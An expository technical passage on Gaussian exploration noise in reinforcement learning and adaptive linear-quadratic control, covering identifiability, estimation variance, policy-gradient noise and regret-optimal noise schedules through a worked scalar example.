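# Gaussian exploration noise in reinforcement learning and control: what it teaches, why it shrinks, and how it relates to entropy regularisation

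## Background: controlling a system while learning it

Gaussian exploration noise is a normally distributed random perturbation that an agent adds to its actions while it is still learning how its surroundings respond to them. Control theory and reinforcement learning both use it. Control theory studies how to steer a system over time, usually with a model of that system. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can improve its behaviour from the results of its past actions. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics, and most of the theory of exploration noise starts from the same view.

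At each time step the system is in some state x, the agent picks an action u, a random disturbance intervenes, and the system moves to a new state. One of Recht's examples is a data centre, where heat moves between servers and cooling equipment in ways that are hard to model. There the state might be the rack temperatures and the action the fan speeds. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. It may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, but on nothing later. Each step also has a cost, which depends on the state and the action, and the agent tries to keep the total low. (Reinforcement learning papers more often write a reward to maximise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

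An agent that does not know the dynamics can exploit, by taking the action that looks best under its current estimate of them, or explore, by acting so that the next observations improve the estimate. These aims conflict. The action that looks best is often close to what the agent has already done in similar states, so repeating it teaches little. Trying something else gives worse results now and helps only by improving later actions. The idea goes back at least to 1960, when the control theorist Feldbaum wrote of the dual nature of control. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) equates Feldbaum's notion with what reinforcement learning calls the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

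### The linear-quadratic problem

Most of the exact results on exploration noise concern one family of problems, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

cost at step t = x(t)'Q x(t) + u(t)'R u(t)

Here x is a vector of n numbers, u is a vector of d numbers, A and B are matrices, and the prime marks a transpose. The disturbance w(t) is drawn independently at each step from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ_w² I. The state weight Q penalises distance from zero, and the action weight R penalises effort. The agent knows Q and R but, in the learning version of the problem, does not know A and B. *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (Wang and Janson, 2022) compares the problem's place in control theory with that of the Gaussian linear model in supervised learning, and notes that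 many real systems are close to linear over their normal range of operation.

If the agent does know A and B, the problem has a clean solution. Over a long horizon the best policy is a fixed linear rule, u = Kx. The matrix K is the gain, and it comes from a second matrix P, the Riccati matrix, which solves an equation in A, B, Q and R alone:

P = Q + A'PA − A'PB (R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

K = −(R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

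The cost-to-go x'Px is the expected extra cost, summed over the whole future, of starting from x instead of from zero. Under the rule u = Kx, the state follows x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t), where A + BK is called the closed-loop matrix. A linear rule has finite average cost exactly when this matrix is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*). The lowest achievable average cost per step is σ_w² times the trace of P.

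### A scalar example

The smallest interesting case has one state variable, one action, and every coefficient equal to one:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with cost x² + u² and Var(w) = 1.

Left alone, this system is a random walk and drifts arbitrarily far from zero. To find the best action, suppose that the cost-to-go has the form Px². From state x, the cost of this step plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state is

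x² + u² + P(x + u)² + P,

where the last P is the expected contribution of the shock, P times Var(w). Setting the derivative in u to zero gives u = −P/(1+P) · x. Substituting this back leaves (1 + P/(1+P)) x² + P. For the guess to be consistent, the coefficient of x² must equal P itself, so P = 1 + P/(1+P). Multiplying through by 1 + P gives

P² = P + 1.

The positive root is P = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. The gain is K = −P/(1+P) = −1/P ≈ −0.618, so the agent cancels about 62% of the deviation at each step, and the closed-loop coefficient is 1 + K ≈ 0.382. The constant P left over in the calculation is the average cost per step, because each step brings a new shock of unit variance, which adds P to the expected future cost. As a check, the state settles to variance 1/(1 − 0.382²) ≈ 1.171 and the cost per unit of state variance is 1 + K² ≈ 1.382, so the average cost per step is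 their product, 1.618.

McCausland's *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (1972) solved the same system without the disturbance, working backwards from a fixed final time. It found that the cost coefficients are ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers, which converge to the golden ratio. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) extended the result to any scalar linear-quadratic problem. With six steps, its coefficients, counted back from the end, are 1, 3/2, 8/5, 21/13, 55/34 and 144/89, and the last agrees with the golden ratio to four decimals. Starting from x = −1, its controller applies 0.618 and moves the state to −0.382. The disturbance changes neither the coefficients nor the best action, because it only adds a constant to the cost-to-go.

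Other gains do worse, some only slightly. For a fixed gain K between −2 and 0, the average cost is (1 + K²)/(1 − (1+K)²).

| Gain K | Closed-loop coefficient | State variance | Average cost | Excess over the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.382 |
| −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.171 | 1.618 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.667 | 0.049 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.778 | 2.889 | 1.271 |

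A gain of −1 cancels the whole deviation at every step, which keeps the state steadiest but uses too much effort. A gain of −0.2 uses less effort but lets the shocks accumulate.

### Acting on an estimate, and counting the loss

When A and B are unknown, the obvious approach is to estimate them from past data, typically by least squares, and then compute K as if the estimates were exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, and *Towards a Dimension-Free Understanding of Adaptive Linear Control* (2021) credits it to Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1957. Recht calls it nominal control.

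Suppose that in the scalar example the agent knows the coefficient on x but estimates the coefficient on u as 0.8, when the truth is 1. The Riccati equation for the estimated system then gives a gain of −0.677. On the true system, this rule has a cost of 1.628 per step, which is 0.010 above the optimum. With an estimate of 0.6, the gain is −0.744 and the excess cost is 0.044. Doubling the error therefore multiplies the excess cost by a little over four. This is consistent with a general theorem of Mania and colleagues, which shows that the excess cost grows as the square of the estimation error once the estimates are accurate enough. If the error is so large that the agent gets the sign of the coefficient on u wrong, it computes a positive gain, which pushes the state away from zero at every step, and the cost grows without bound.

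Regret adds up these losses over the whole learning period. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) defines it over T steps as the sum of the agent's actual costs minus T times the optimal average cost J*, which is 1.618 in the example. An agent that kept the gain at −0.5 would have an expected regret of about 49 over a thousand steps and about ten times that over ten thousand. If the agent keeps learning, its excess cost per step falls towards zero and its regret grows more slowly than T. Regret therefore includes both the cost of exploring and the cost of acting on poor estimates when the agent has explored too little.

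Actual costs depend on random shocks, so even the optimal policy has a regret that fluctuates by an amount of order √T. Vignola and colleagues therefore bound the expected regret, although a rare estimate that destabilises the system can add enough cost to affect the average. Wang and Janson instead subtract the cost that the optimal controller would itself have incurred. Lai introduced regret to linear-quadratic control in 1986, with results for the limit of infinite data. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved the first bound for a finite number of steps in 2011.

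### Noise from the system and noise from the agent

An agent explores with Gaussian noise when it plays

u = Kx + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ).

The term Kx is the baseline action, which a deterministic policy would take. The exploration noise ε is independent of the past and of the disturbance w. Its covariance Σ is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of the action's components. In the scalar case, Σ is a single number s². The rule therefore assigns each state x a probability distribution over actions, N(Kx, Σ), which makes it a random policy, or a relaxed control in control theory. In the example, the baseline action at x = 2 is −1.236. With s = 0.1, about two thirds of the actions drawn there fall within 0.1 of that value.

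While learning, the agent has only an estimate of K. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) analyses the combination of a certainty-equivalent gain and white Gaussian noise. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) defines an exploration policy more broadly, as any function of past data and an auxiliary random signal. Such a policy is meant to provide excitation, meaning enough variety in states and actions to determine the unknown parameters from the data.

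The state equation now contains two random terms. In the example, under the optimal gain, it reads x(t+1) = 0.382 x(t) + ε(t) + w(t). Both shocks affect the state in the same way, but the agent draws ε itself, so it knows the value, sets the variance and can stop at any time. It never observes w, and could calculate it afterwards as x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t) only if it already knew A and B. The variance of w sets the minimum average cost that any policy can achieve, 1.618 in the example, and the agent's choice to add ε raises the cost above that minimum. Wang and Janson use different notation, writing ε for the system's noise and η for the agent's.

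### Entropy as a measure of randomness

Differential entropy puts a number on how spread out a random policy is. For a probability density p it is h(p) = −∫ p(u) ln p(u) du, the average of −ln p. For a d-dimensional Gaussian with covariance Σ,

−ln p(u) = ½ ln((2π)^d det Σ) + ½ (u − μ)'Σ⁻¹(u − μ).

The quadratic term (u − μ)'Σ⁻¹(u − μ) has expected value d, so the entropy is

h = ½ ln((2πe)^d det Σ).

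The entropy of N(Kx, Σ) does not depend on the mean, so it is the same in every state and depends only on the noise. In one dimension, with standard deviation s, the entropy is ½ ln(2πe s²), which is 1.419 for s² = 1 and −0.884 for s² = 0.01. Doubling s always adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Unlike the entropy of a discrete distribution, it can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity as s shrinks to zero and the policy becomes deterministic. It also depends on units, so measuring the action in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100 to the entropy of the same physical behaviour. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, use entropy to measure how much an agent explores. They object that most earlier work added exploration to the problem as an ad hoc choice, when it could emerge from the optimisation itself.

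### Continuous time

Wang and colleagues work in continuous time, where the state follows a stochastic differential equation, dx = b(x,u) dt + σ(x,u) dW, with drift b and volatility σ. The equation describes the limit of a process with time steps of length Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero. Over each step, the state changes by about b Δt plus σ times an independent Gaussian shock with mean zero and variance Δt. In the limit, the running sum of the shocks converges to Brownian motion W, a continuous but very jagged random path whose change over any interval is Gaussian with variance equal to the interval's length. The shocks need variance Δt so that the 1/Δt shocks in one unit of time have a total variance of one, whatever the step length. With Δt = 0.01, a shock has standard deviation 0.1 while the drift contributes only 0.01 b, so noise dominates over short times and drift over long ones. The scalar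 example fits this model exactly, because if the agent holds u fixed for one unit of time in dx = u dt + dW, the state moves from x to x + u + w, where w is a standard normal shock.

### Three questions

Suppose the agent in the example no longer knows the coefficients on x and u. What can it learn from the noise ε that it can't learn from the system's own noise w? How fast should the variance s² fall as the estimates improve, given that more variance makes control worse? And if the agent adds an entropy bonus to its objective instead of setting s² by hand, does it end up with the same Gaussian policy?

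## How random perturbations of the action reveal an unknown system

In the learning version of the scalar example, the agent must estimate a and b in

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

where both happen to equal 1. The system's own shocks keep the state moving, so the agent never runs short of data. But as long as it follows a fixed linear rule, those data determine only one combination of a and b, however many it collects.

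### What a linear rule hides

Least squares regresses the next state on x and u. It can separate their effects only if u sometimes varies in a way that x does not. Under u = Kx this never happens. The action is a fixed multiple of the state, so the two regressors are collinear and the state equation reduces to

x(t+1) = (a + bK) x(t) + w(t).

The data depend on a and b only through a + bK. Pick any number δ and replace (a, b) with (a − δK, b + δ). The extra terms cancel, because (a − δK) + (b + δ)K = a + bK, and so the two systems produce the same states, actions and costs from the same shocks. With matrices the family is (A − ΔK, B + Δ), where Δ is any n × d matrix, so nd of the n² + nd unknown entries stay hidden. Here are three members of the family for K = −0.618:

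| δ | a | b | Closed-loop coefficient under K | Average cost under K | Optimal gain | Optimal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.382 | 1.528 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.5 | 1.309 | 1.5 | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.683 | 1.596 |

The rule K = −0.618 is best only in the middle row, and an agent that always uses it can't find out which row it is in.

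Simchowitz and Foster build their lower bound on regret from this family. They take one system with optimal gain K and consider its neighbours (A − ΔK, B + Δ). To first order, a neighbour's optimal gain differs from K by (R + B'PB)⁻¹Δ'P(A + BK), which is 0.236 per unit of δ in the example. To control every neighbour well, an agent must therefore learn Δ. It can do so only by departing from K, which increases its regret on the original system by an amount discussed in the next section. Tsiamis and colleagues describe the same conflict through the estimator, whose error diverges as the policy approaches the optimal one.

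Certainty equivalence can even settle on a suboptimal gain. Suppose the agent estimates a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The optimal gain for that system is −0.5, which gives a predicted closed-loop coefficient of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and a predicted cost of 1.667. When the agent applies this gain to the true system, the closed-loop coefficient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the cost is again 1.667. Because the observations match its predictions, the agent has no reason to revise its estimate, and its cost stays 0.049 per step above the optimum.

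Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, describe this trap in general. Outside a negligible set of true systems, the least-squares estimates converge, but possibly to the wrong values. They are correct only on the excited subspace, the directions of (x, u) in which the data keep accumulating. In the example, that is the direction (1, K), and the error can persist along (−K, 1), the direction of the hidden family. Campi and Kumar also note that a false limit never has a lower optimal cost than the true system, because a self-confirming estimate predicts the cost the agent actually incurs, and no policy can do better than the true optimum. They use this to escape the trap without exploration noise, by adding to the least-squares criterion a small penalty on estimates with a high optimal cost. The penalty's weight grows without bound, but more slowly than log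 t, so that it doesn't spoil the estimate of the closed loop.

### The information that noise adds

The more common escape is to add exploration noise ε of variance s² to the baseline action, which turns the state equation into

x(t+1) = (a + bK) x(t) + b ε(t) + w(t).

The agent knows x(t) and ε(t), which are uncorrelated. A regression on both gives the coefficients a + bK on x and b on ε, and subtracting bK from the first gives a.

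The size of the errors comes from the information matrix, which measures how sharply the data constrain the parameters. For one step it is the average of zz' divided by σ_w², where z = (x, u). If v is the variance of the state, the average of zz' has the entries

- v for x with itself,
- Kv for x with u,
- K²v + s² for u with itself.

Its determinant is v(K²v + s²) − K²v² = v s². Without exploration noise this is zero, the matrix has no inverse, and the variance of the estimates is infinite. With noise, the inverse exists, and for large T the errors after T steps have approximately these variances:

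- estimate of b: σ_w² / (T s²)
- estimate of a: σ_w² / (T v) + K² σ_w² / (T s²)
- estimate of a + bK: σ_w² / (T v)

If the noise variance changes from step to step, the sum S of the variances so far replaces T s². In the example, σ_w = 1, so the variance of the estimate of b is about 1/S. The third variance is finite even when s = 0, because the system's shocks make x vary.

With s = 0.1 and a thousand steps, S = 10 and the standard error of b is 0.32. The standard error of a + bK is 0.029, about eleven times smaller, and that of a is 0.20. The errors in a and b have a correlation of 0.99, because an estimate with b too high must have a too high by 0.618 times as much to keep a + bK close to its true value. Cutting the standard error of b to 0.1 takes S = 100, which means ten thousand steps at s = 0.1 or a hundred steps at s = 1.

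The system noise w helps estimation by exciting the state, but it also makes the effect of each ε harder to measure. If σ_w doubles, the variance of b's estimate quadruples. The variance of the estimate of a + bK hardly changes, because v grows along with σ_w².

With several actions, the covariance of the errors in each row of B is σ_w² Σ⁻¹/T. The estimate of B therefore stays uncertain in any direction of the action space where Σ is small. If a data centre's controller always perturbs two fans by the same amount, Σ is singular, and the controller learns only what happens when both fans change speed together.

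Simchowitz and Foster's upper bound uses the two speeds of learning. Their algorithm re-estimates the system in epochs whose length τ doubles each time. The squared error of the estimate is about nd/(s²τ) in the nd hidden directions and at most about n²/τ in the other directions.

### Learning from the cost instead of the next state

An agent can also learn from the noise without estimating a or b. It perturbs the action, checks whether the total cost that follows is higher or lower than usual, and shifts its baseline action towards perturbations that lowered the cost. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE.

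Let π_θ(u|x) be the density of a random policy with parameters θ, and let c(u) be the cost that follows action u. Since ∇π = π ∇ln π, the gradient of the expected cost is

∇_θ ∫ c(u) π_θ(u|x) du = E[ c(u) ∇_θ ln π_θ(u|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average that the agent can estimate by acting and recording the results. The factor ∇_θ ln π_θ, known as the score, depends only on the agent's policy. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of policy terms and transition terms. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ, so the method needs no model of the system.

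For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and covariance Σ, the only part of ln π that depends on μ is −½(u − μ)'Σ⁻¹(u − μ). Its derivative in μ is Σ⁻¹(u − μ), so the chain rule gives the score as Σ⁻¹(u − μ)∇μ, where ∇μ is the derivative of the mean in θ. If μ = Kx and the parameter is the gain K, the score is Σ⁻¹εx', where ε = u − Kx is the exploration noise.

The factor Σ⁻¹ turns "cost went up when ε was positive" into a slope per unit of action. It also amplifies everything else that made the cost vary. Suppose the agent is at x = 2 and its baseline action is −1, when the best action is −1.236. Count as the total cost the cost of this step plus Px² at the next state, with P = 1.618. The true slope is 1.236, so the agent should lower its action. One draw of ε gives the estimate ε × (total cost)/s². Its average is exactly 1.236, and its standard deviation depends on s as follows:

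| Noise s | Standard deviation, raw cost | Standard deviation, average cost subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.9 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| 0.01 | 914 | 396 |

For small s, the variance in the middle column is about the mean square of the total cost, divided by s². Most of this cost does not depend on ε. At x = 2 the agent would incur about 8.2 whatever it did, and the estimator multiplies the whole cost by ε/s².

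A baseline is a number, which may depend on the state, that the agent subtracts from the cost before multiplying. It is unrelated to the baseline action. Subtracting it does not change the average of the estimate, because ε has mean zero and is independent of the state. If the baseline is the expected cost of 8.2, the leading term falls from the mean square of the cost to its variance, which gives the last column. The remaining term comes from the effect of the shock w on the next state, which no function of the current state can predict, and it still grows as 1/s².

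Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the variance of the gradient estimate exactly for linear systems with a random initial state and no disturbance. When the exploration noise σ is small next to the spread σ₀ of initial states, the variance grows as σ₀⁶/σ². The dominant term comes from the part of the return that depends only on the initial state, which a state-dependent baseline would remove. The algorithm learns the noise covariance along with the gain, and they prove that, when actions carry a cost, the gradient with respect to the covariance vanishes only at zero noise. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the region where the gradient estimates are worst. In their experiments, exact gradient descent could reach nearly deterministic policies, but the stochastic version often failed to converge.

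Variance reduction helps in practice. In a five-dimensional problem, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) compared runs that used all 500 rollouts of each update for the gradient with runs that set aside 100 of them for variance reduction. The second group converged faster and varied less, at both levels of system noise. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) derived bounds on the variance of the gradient estimate and measured how fast REINFORCE converged. The variance bounds alone did not fully account for the effect of the action noise, which may also change the size of the gradient and regularise the problem.

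With both methods, the error variance is inversely proportional to the summed noise variance. In the example, the constant of proportionality is 1 for least squares and about 16 for the slope at x = 2, with the baseline and small s. This comparison is rough because the two methods estimate different quantities. The larger practical difference is probably that b is a fixed property of the system, so the agent can reuse it in every state and for every later gain, whereas a cost slope applies only to the policy that produced it.

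### Why the noise should be independent

If ε correlates with the state x, part of it only changes the gain. We can write ε = κx + ε', with ε' uncorrelated with x. The action is then (K + κ)x + ε', and only ε' helps to separate a from b. If the correlation is ρ, the information about b falls from S to (1 − ρ²)S, so at ρ = 0.9 only 19% remains.

Correlation with past noise causes the same problem indirectly, because the state already contains the past noise. Suppose each ε is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh draw, and that ε has overall variance s². In the scalar example, the squared correlation between ε and x is then about 0.016 at s = 0.1 and 0.53 at s = 1. Autocorrelation therefore does almost no harm to a least-squares agent whose noise is small compared with the system's own, but it wastes about half of the information when the agent's noise is large. The estimates remain consistent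 in either case.

Correlated noise harms the score method more. Suppose the later cost changes by g₀ for each unit of noise now and by g₁ for each unit at the next step. An agent that multiplies the cost by ε(t)/s² gets g₀ on average if the draws are independent. If successive draws have correlation 0.9, it gets g₀ + 0.9g₁, and so attributes part of the next action's effect to the present one. The correct score for correlated noise comes from the joint density of the whole sequence. Using the one-step score instead biases the gradient, and more data will not remove the bias. Similarly, subtracting a baseline is harmless only if ε has mean zero given the state.

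*Optimal scheduling of entropy regulariser for continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2022) gives a further reason to use independent noise in continuous time, with a proof for Gaussian policies executed on a time grid. Some robotics designers still prefer correlated noise because it produces smoother motion.

### When the system supplies enough excitation by itself

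More generally, for any policy, the variance of b's estimate is σ_w² divided by the residual sum of squares from regressing u on x. Exploration noise can make this sum large, but so can anything else that stops the action from being a fixed multiple of the state.

A changing gain is one example. If the agent uses the gain K = −0.618 for five hundred steps and K = −0.5 for another five hundred, it can estimate two closed-loop coefficients, and b is their difference divided by 0.118. The division magnifies the errors, so the standard error of b is about 0.48, compared with 0.32 for a thousand steps with s = 0.1. Certainty equivalence changes its gain whenever it updates the estimates, which helps early on, but the changes die out as the estimates settle. In problems with a finite horizon, the optimal gain varies with time because it depends on how much time is left. Szpruch and colleagues cite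 a result for repeated episodes of a continuous-time problem: if the agent knows in advance that the optimal control of the true system reveals the parameters, it can act greedily throughout and still have only logarithmic regret. They warn that a greedy policy does not in general reveal the parameters.

Prior knowledge can also make the noise unnecessary. An agent that knows b can find a by subtracting bK from a + bK. An agent that knows a can find b if K is not zero, and after a thousand steps at K = −0.618 the standard error of its estimate is about 0.05. In higher dimensions, the gain matrix must instead have full row rank, so that the feedback alone moves every component of the action independently.

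The hidden part of a system doesn't always matter. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, calls a change in the parameters invisible if it leaves the closed loop under the optimal gain unchanged, and asks whether it also leaves the optimal gain unchanged. In one example, the state has two components, a single action moves only the first, and the optimal rule sets the action to −0.3 times that component. If the action also pushes the second component with strength s, and the first component leaks into the second with strength 0.3s, the two effects cancel under the optimal rule. The agent can't see the change, but it loses nothing, because the optimal gain is the same for every s. If instead the strength of the action on the first component rises by s, and that component's own persistence rises by 0.3s, the change is also invisible, but the size of the optimal gain changes at a rate of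 0.15 per unit of s.

Liu proves that this distinction separates logarithmic from square-root regret near a known reference system when the optimal gain varies with the parameters. Harmless directions are rare. If the matrix A is invertible, the only ones come from redundant parameters that change neither A nor B. The scalar example with a = 1 therefore has none. With a = 0, changing b would be harmless, because the optimal control of a system without memory is zero whatever b is.

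*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) shows that a policy with sublinear regret automatically gives consistent estimates only if A has full rank. The scalar example illustrates why. If an agent knew that the optimal gain was −0.618 and the closed-loop coefficient was 0.382, it could use the Riccati equation to recover b = 1. Good long-run control therefore implies that the agent has identified the system, but playing the optimal gain doesn't tell the agent that the gain is optimal, so it still has to get that information some other way.

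### From dual control to diminishing excitation

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) poses the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop system that must learn and control at the same time, and leaves the solution to later parts. *Dual control theory. II* derives an optimal algorithm in general form, first for open-loop systems and then for closed-loop ones. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes dual control as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the system to the required state.

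Feldbaum's controller chooses its trial actions through an optimisation that accounts for what it will learn from each action, rather than adding random noise by rule. In principle, one can solve the linear-quadratic problem this way by treating the unknown parameters as hidden states. But Duncan, Guo and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *Adaptive Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that this approach had produced no explicit controllers in general, because the resulting problems are too hard to analyse and to compute. Certainty equivalence with a little added noise is the easier substitute.

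Identifying a system by least squares requires knowing when the estimates converge on data that the controller itself has generated. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, proved that they are consistent if the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix grows faster than the logarithm of the largest. This is slightly stronger than the condition many researchers in the 1970s believed was enough, that the smallest eigenvalue grows without bound. *Adaptive Tracking Control with Binary-Valued Output Observations* (2024) calls Lai and Wei's condition the weakest possible excitation condition.

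In the scalar example, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to T and the smallest in proportion to S, so the condition holds if S grows faster than log T. The noise variance can therefore shrink to zero. A variance of 1/√t at step t is large enough, since S is then about 2√T, but 1/t is slightly too small, since S then grows only as fast as log T.

Lai and Wei later applied these ideas to self-tuning regulators, controllers that re-estimate the system as they run and act on the latest estimate. A catalogue of mathematical papers lists "white-noise probing inputs" among the keywords of their *Asymptotically Efficient Self-Tuning Regulators* (1987). For the quadratic-cost problem, Campi and Kumar credit Chen and Guo with the method of adding dither (a small random signal) to the control, or occasionally breaking the feedback loop, in ways small or rare enough not to raise the long-run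 cost.

Duncan and colleagues extended the method to continuous time. Their controller adds white noise of diminishing size to a certainty-equivalent rule, and they prove that the estimates converge to the true system and that the long-run average cost is optimal. They assume only that the system is controllable and that the cost reflects every part of the state. Their result also covers systems with no disturbance, in which a stable linear rule alone would bring the state to rest and the data would soon stop providing information.

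## How fast the noise should shrink

For the estimates to converge in the scalar example, S, the sum of the noise variances so far, has to grow faster than log T. Many exploration schedules meet this condition, including those whose variance falls as t^(−0.1) or t^(−0.9). These schedules perform very differently, and choosing between them requires comparing the performance lost to the noise itself with the performance lost to estimation errors that more noise would have removed.

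### What it costs to miss the best action

The calculation that gave P = 1.618 also gives the price of noise. For any state x and action u in the example,

x² + u² + P(x + u)² = Px² + (1 + P)(u − Kx)².

Expanding both sides and using P² = P + 1 confirms the equation. The left side is the cost of this step plus the cost-to-go of the next state, without the constant P that the shock adds. The best action, u = Kx, therefore has a cost of Px². Missing it by e adds 2.618e², of which e² comes from the effort and 1.618e² from the displacement of the next state.

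When the steps of a long run are added up, the cost-to-go at the end of each step cancels against the cost-to-go at the start of the next. The expected regret is then 2.618 times the expected sum of squared misses, plus a boundary term that depends only on the first and last states. Vignola and colleagues prove the general version, in which the matrix R + B'PB replaces 2.618. The result holds for any policy that uses only past observations and keeps the state's variance finite, even if the policy is nonlinear or random.

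An agent with an estimated gain K̂ and exploration noise ε misses the best action by (K̂ − K)x + ε. Since ε is independent of x, the cross term averages to zero, and the excess cost per step has two parts:

- 2.618 s² for the noise
- 2.618 v (K̂ − K)² for the error in the gain, where v ≈ 1.171 is the variance of the state

Noise with s = 0.1 adds 0.026 to the cost per step, which is 1.6% of the optimal cost. Noise with s = 1 adds 2.618, which is more than the optimal cost.

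The agent learns a + bK quickly whatever it does, so the error that matters most lies along the hidden family, where a mistake of δ in b comes with a mistake of 0.618δ in a. It shifts the gain by −0.236δ and costs 2.618 × 1.171 × 0.236² δ² ≈ 0.171δ² per step. (The proof by Mania and colleagues that the excess cost is quadratic in the estimation error uses the matrix form of this gain formula.) The variance of the estimate of b is about 1/S, so the expected excess cost at each step is about

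2.618 s² + 0.171/S.

### Balancing the two costs

Suppose the variance at step t is c t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total loss from the noise then grows as T^(1−α). S also grows as T^(1−α), so the total loss from the errors grows as T^α. The larger of the two exponents is smallest when α = 1/2.

With s² = c/√t, S is about 2c√t, and summing both costs over T steps gives a regret of about

(5.24c + 0.171/c) √T.

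This total is smallest at c = 0.18, where the noise and the errors contribute equally and the total is 1.89√T. Over 10,000 steps that is 189, compared with an optimal cost of 16,180. The table compares this schedule with others. The first four rows all use c = 0.18.

| Noise variance at step t | Cost of noise, T = 10,000 | Cost of errors, T = 10,000 | Regret, T = 10,000 | Regret, T = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
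| 0.18, constant | 4,712 | 9 | 4,721 | 471,000 |
| 0.18 t^(−1/3) | 328 | 41 | 369 | 7,259 |
| 0.18 t^(−1/2) | 94 | 95 | 189 | 1,891 |
| 0.18 t^(−2/3) | 30 | 220 | 251 | 4,886 |
| All at the start, sized for T | 67 | 67 | 134 | 1,337 |

The best c depends on the system, which the agent doesn't know, but using double or half the best value raises the regret by only 25%. A tenfold error multiplies it by about five.

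The last row of the table applies if the agent knows T in advance. Earlier information benefits more of the later steps, so the agent should do all its exploring at the start. If the noise it adds there has total variance S, the regret is about 2.618 S + 0.171 T/S. The best S is 0.255√T, which gives a regret of 1.34√T. This is lower than before by a factor of √2 but still grows as √T. For T = 10,000, the best S is 25.5, which could be 26 steps of noise with s = 1 or a single push of about 5 units.

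Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois (2022), in *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization*, reach the same conclusion from an approximate model that also adds the regret from noise to the regret from errors. When linear feedback alone doesn't reveal some of the system's parameters, the plan with the lowest regret in their model puts all the excitation in the first step. With one such parameter, their formula gives the same 1.34√T. They also simulated a first-order system for 100,000 steps at each of a hundred levels of system noise, and a well-chosen initial pulse always had lower regret than well-chosen 1/√t noise. However, they chose the pulse size by trying many sizes on the true system. A real agent would need to know the system's parameters and noise variance to find the best size, and that pulse might be larger than the equipment can take, so they accept that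 decaying noise may remain the practical choice.

### How far to trust these figures

All of these numbers are leading-order estimates and are somewhat too low, partly because the quadratic rule is accurate only for small errors. If the agent underestimates b by 0.2 along the hidden family, the true excess cost is 0.0127 per step, and if it overestimates b by 0.2, the excess is 0.0040. These average 0.0083, but the rule gives 0.0068 for both. The difference matters because, under the 0.18/√t schedule, the standard error of b is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps.

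The estimates also leave out the error in a + bK. The variance of this error falls as 1/t even without the noise, and a similar calculation shows that the error adds about 1.8 ln T to the regret. At T = 10,000 this is 17, almost a tenth of the main term. At T = 1,000,000 it is 25, which hardly matters.

The early steps are a more serious problem. After a hundred steps of this schedule, the estimate of b from exploration noise alone has a standard error of about 0.55, so it has the wrong sign in roughly one run in thirty. The quadratic rule does not describe the losses that follow. Any practical algorithm therefore needs to start with more noise or a safer gain.

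Wang and Janson (2020), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, provide an independent check on part of the calculation. They study an agent that updates its estimates at every step and adds noise of variance τ² t^(−1/2) log^α t, with α above 3/2. They prove that the ratio of its regret to

2τ² Tr(R + B'PB) √T log^α T

converges to one. In the example, without the logarithm, this is 5.24τ²√T, the noise term derived above. There is no counterpart of 0.171/c, because the logarithmic factor makes the noise slightly larger than the balance requires and the errors become negligible in comparison. In simulations of a stable and an unstable system, the formulas described the agent's behaviour well even at early time steps.

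In the example, the product of their formulas for the regret and for the variance of the estimate of B tends to 2.618 for every rate of noise decay in the range they study. Halving the standard error of b therefore requires four times the regret.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

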